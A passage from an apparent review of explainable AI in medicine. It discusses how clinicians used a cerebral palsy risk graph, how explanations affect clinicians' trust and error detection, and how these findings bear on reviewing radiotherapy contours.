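Some clinicians have found a detailed view of the software's output more useful than an account of how it works. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian project for 18 months as its developers tried to make a prediction program trustworthy to hospital clinicians. The program estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the infant moving. Specialists usually cannot diagnose the condition with confidence until a child is between one and two years old.

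Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, and when the developers asked them what they wanted, they found it hard to say. The developers therefore showed them the program's risk estimates without explanation and watched how they reacted.

The program estimated a risk of 1% for the second infant, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked whether she could see what the program had detected in the video. Later, the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying the same ten seconds until they all saw the sign that one of them had noticed. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the program's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video. Clinicians could use it to find and rewatch the stretches with high estimates.

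The third infant had an overall risk of 8%, and the graph rose towards the end. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. They could therefore explain the raised estimate and disregard it.

The program estimated the eighth infant's risk at 76%, although the clinicians had judged it low. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements. The infant did not do very well on the assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

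The graph evidently made the clinicians examine the evidence again. The infants were too young for a confident diagnosis, so it is unknown whether this corrected an oversight or whether a wrong prediction caused unnecessary concern. The study also included only nine infants and had no comparison group of clinicians working with a different explanation. The hospital allowed the developers to show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the program could not influence that first decision. Software that shows its answer at the start might have affected the clinicians quite differently.

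Sporsem and colleagues relate the graph to "evaluative AI", the computer scientist Tim Miller's idea that software should present evidence for and against several possible answers instead of recommending one and defending it. This approach takes more effort from the user, which may limit its value in quick, routine decisions.

### Why trust is a different outcome

The cerebral palsy project aimed to make clinicians trust the program, and one of its developers described explainability in terms of how much they trusted the output. Many studies also measure trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. This does not show whether those clinicians caught more errors, and they will catch fewer if an explanation increases their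 trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a small Italian study, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital, with three types of explanation. Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five incorrect ones, and on average they agreed with 86% of the ten. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the incorrect predictions, even if they accepted every correct one.

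The clinicians most liked an explanation called SHAP, which lists how much each patient characteristic raised or lowered the prediction. They liked its simplicity, but that does not show it helped them spot wrong predictions. The study had no group without explanations, so the high rate of agreement may have had other causes, such as clinicians seeing all the correct predictions first. The researchers also counted a prediction as incorrect if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

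An explanation that exposes errors may lower trust in the software. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three types of explanation for software that determines how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists most trusted the type that resembled clinical reasoning. Another type helped them find local errors by letting them check individual lesions. When they found errors, their confidence in the software fell, which is a good result if the software was wrong.

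Accuracy and trust can also move in opposite directions across a whole study. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians rated their trust in AI support that explained each feature's contribution at 4.62 on average, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist.

### From a diagnosis to a contour

A diagnosis is a single answer about a whole image, so a doctor who doubts it has to work out which part of the image to examine. The boxes on the radiographs, the heat maps in Milan and the five-second graph all help with this. A contour is drawn on the image itself, so the reviewer already knows where to look. The benefit found in Milan is therefore weak evidence that heat maps would help reviewers check contours.

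Software omissions are also a danger in contouring. Taib and colleagues found that readers searched less thoroughly when the program had missed a cancer, and a contour that stops short may likewise discourage an oncologist from examining the tissue beyond it. Most explanations concern something the software has found, so they offer little help with what it missed. The lung lesion experiment is consistent with this, since explanations helped radiologists reject false alarms but did not raise the detection rate.

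The percentages from diagnosis do not apply to contouring. A radiologist can replace a wrong BI-RADS category with the right one in a moment, but an oncologist who rejects part of a contour has to redraw it and may stop before the error is fully corrected, as the physicians in Essen did. A contouring trial therefore also needs to measure how much of each error remains.

Diagnosis and contouring differ less for a CTV, because the scan alone cannot show where its edge belongs. A written reason could help the oncologist by giving them something to check against the patient's record, much as step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. It could also lead oncologists to agree sooner with right and wrong advice alike, as the box did with physicians at Johns Hopkins. Both effects are plausible, and the trials in diagnosis cannot show which is more likely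 for oncologists.

A trial could test this by giving oncologists CTVs from a network whose training contours had all omitted one nodal region. The same computation would produce both the errors and the explanations. In Milan, the researchers altered the recommendations after the network had produced them. One group would see only the contours, and another would also see the explanations. Both groups would also draw some CTVs without software, to show whether they would have included the region on their own.
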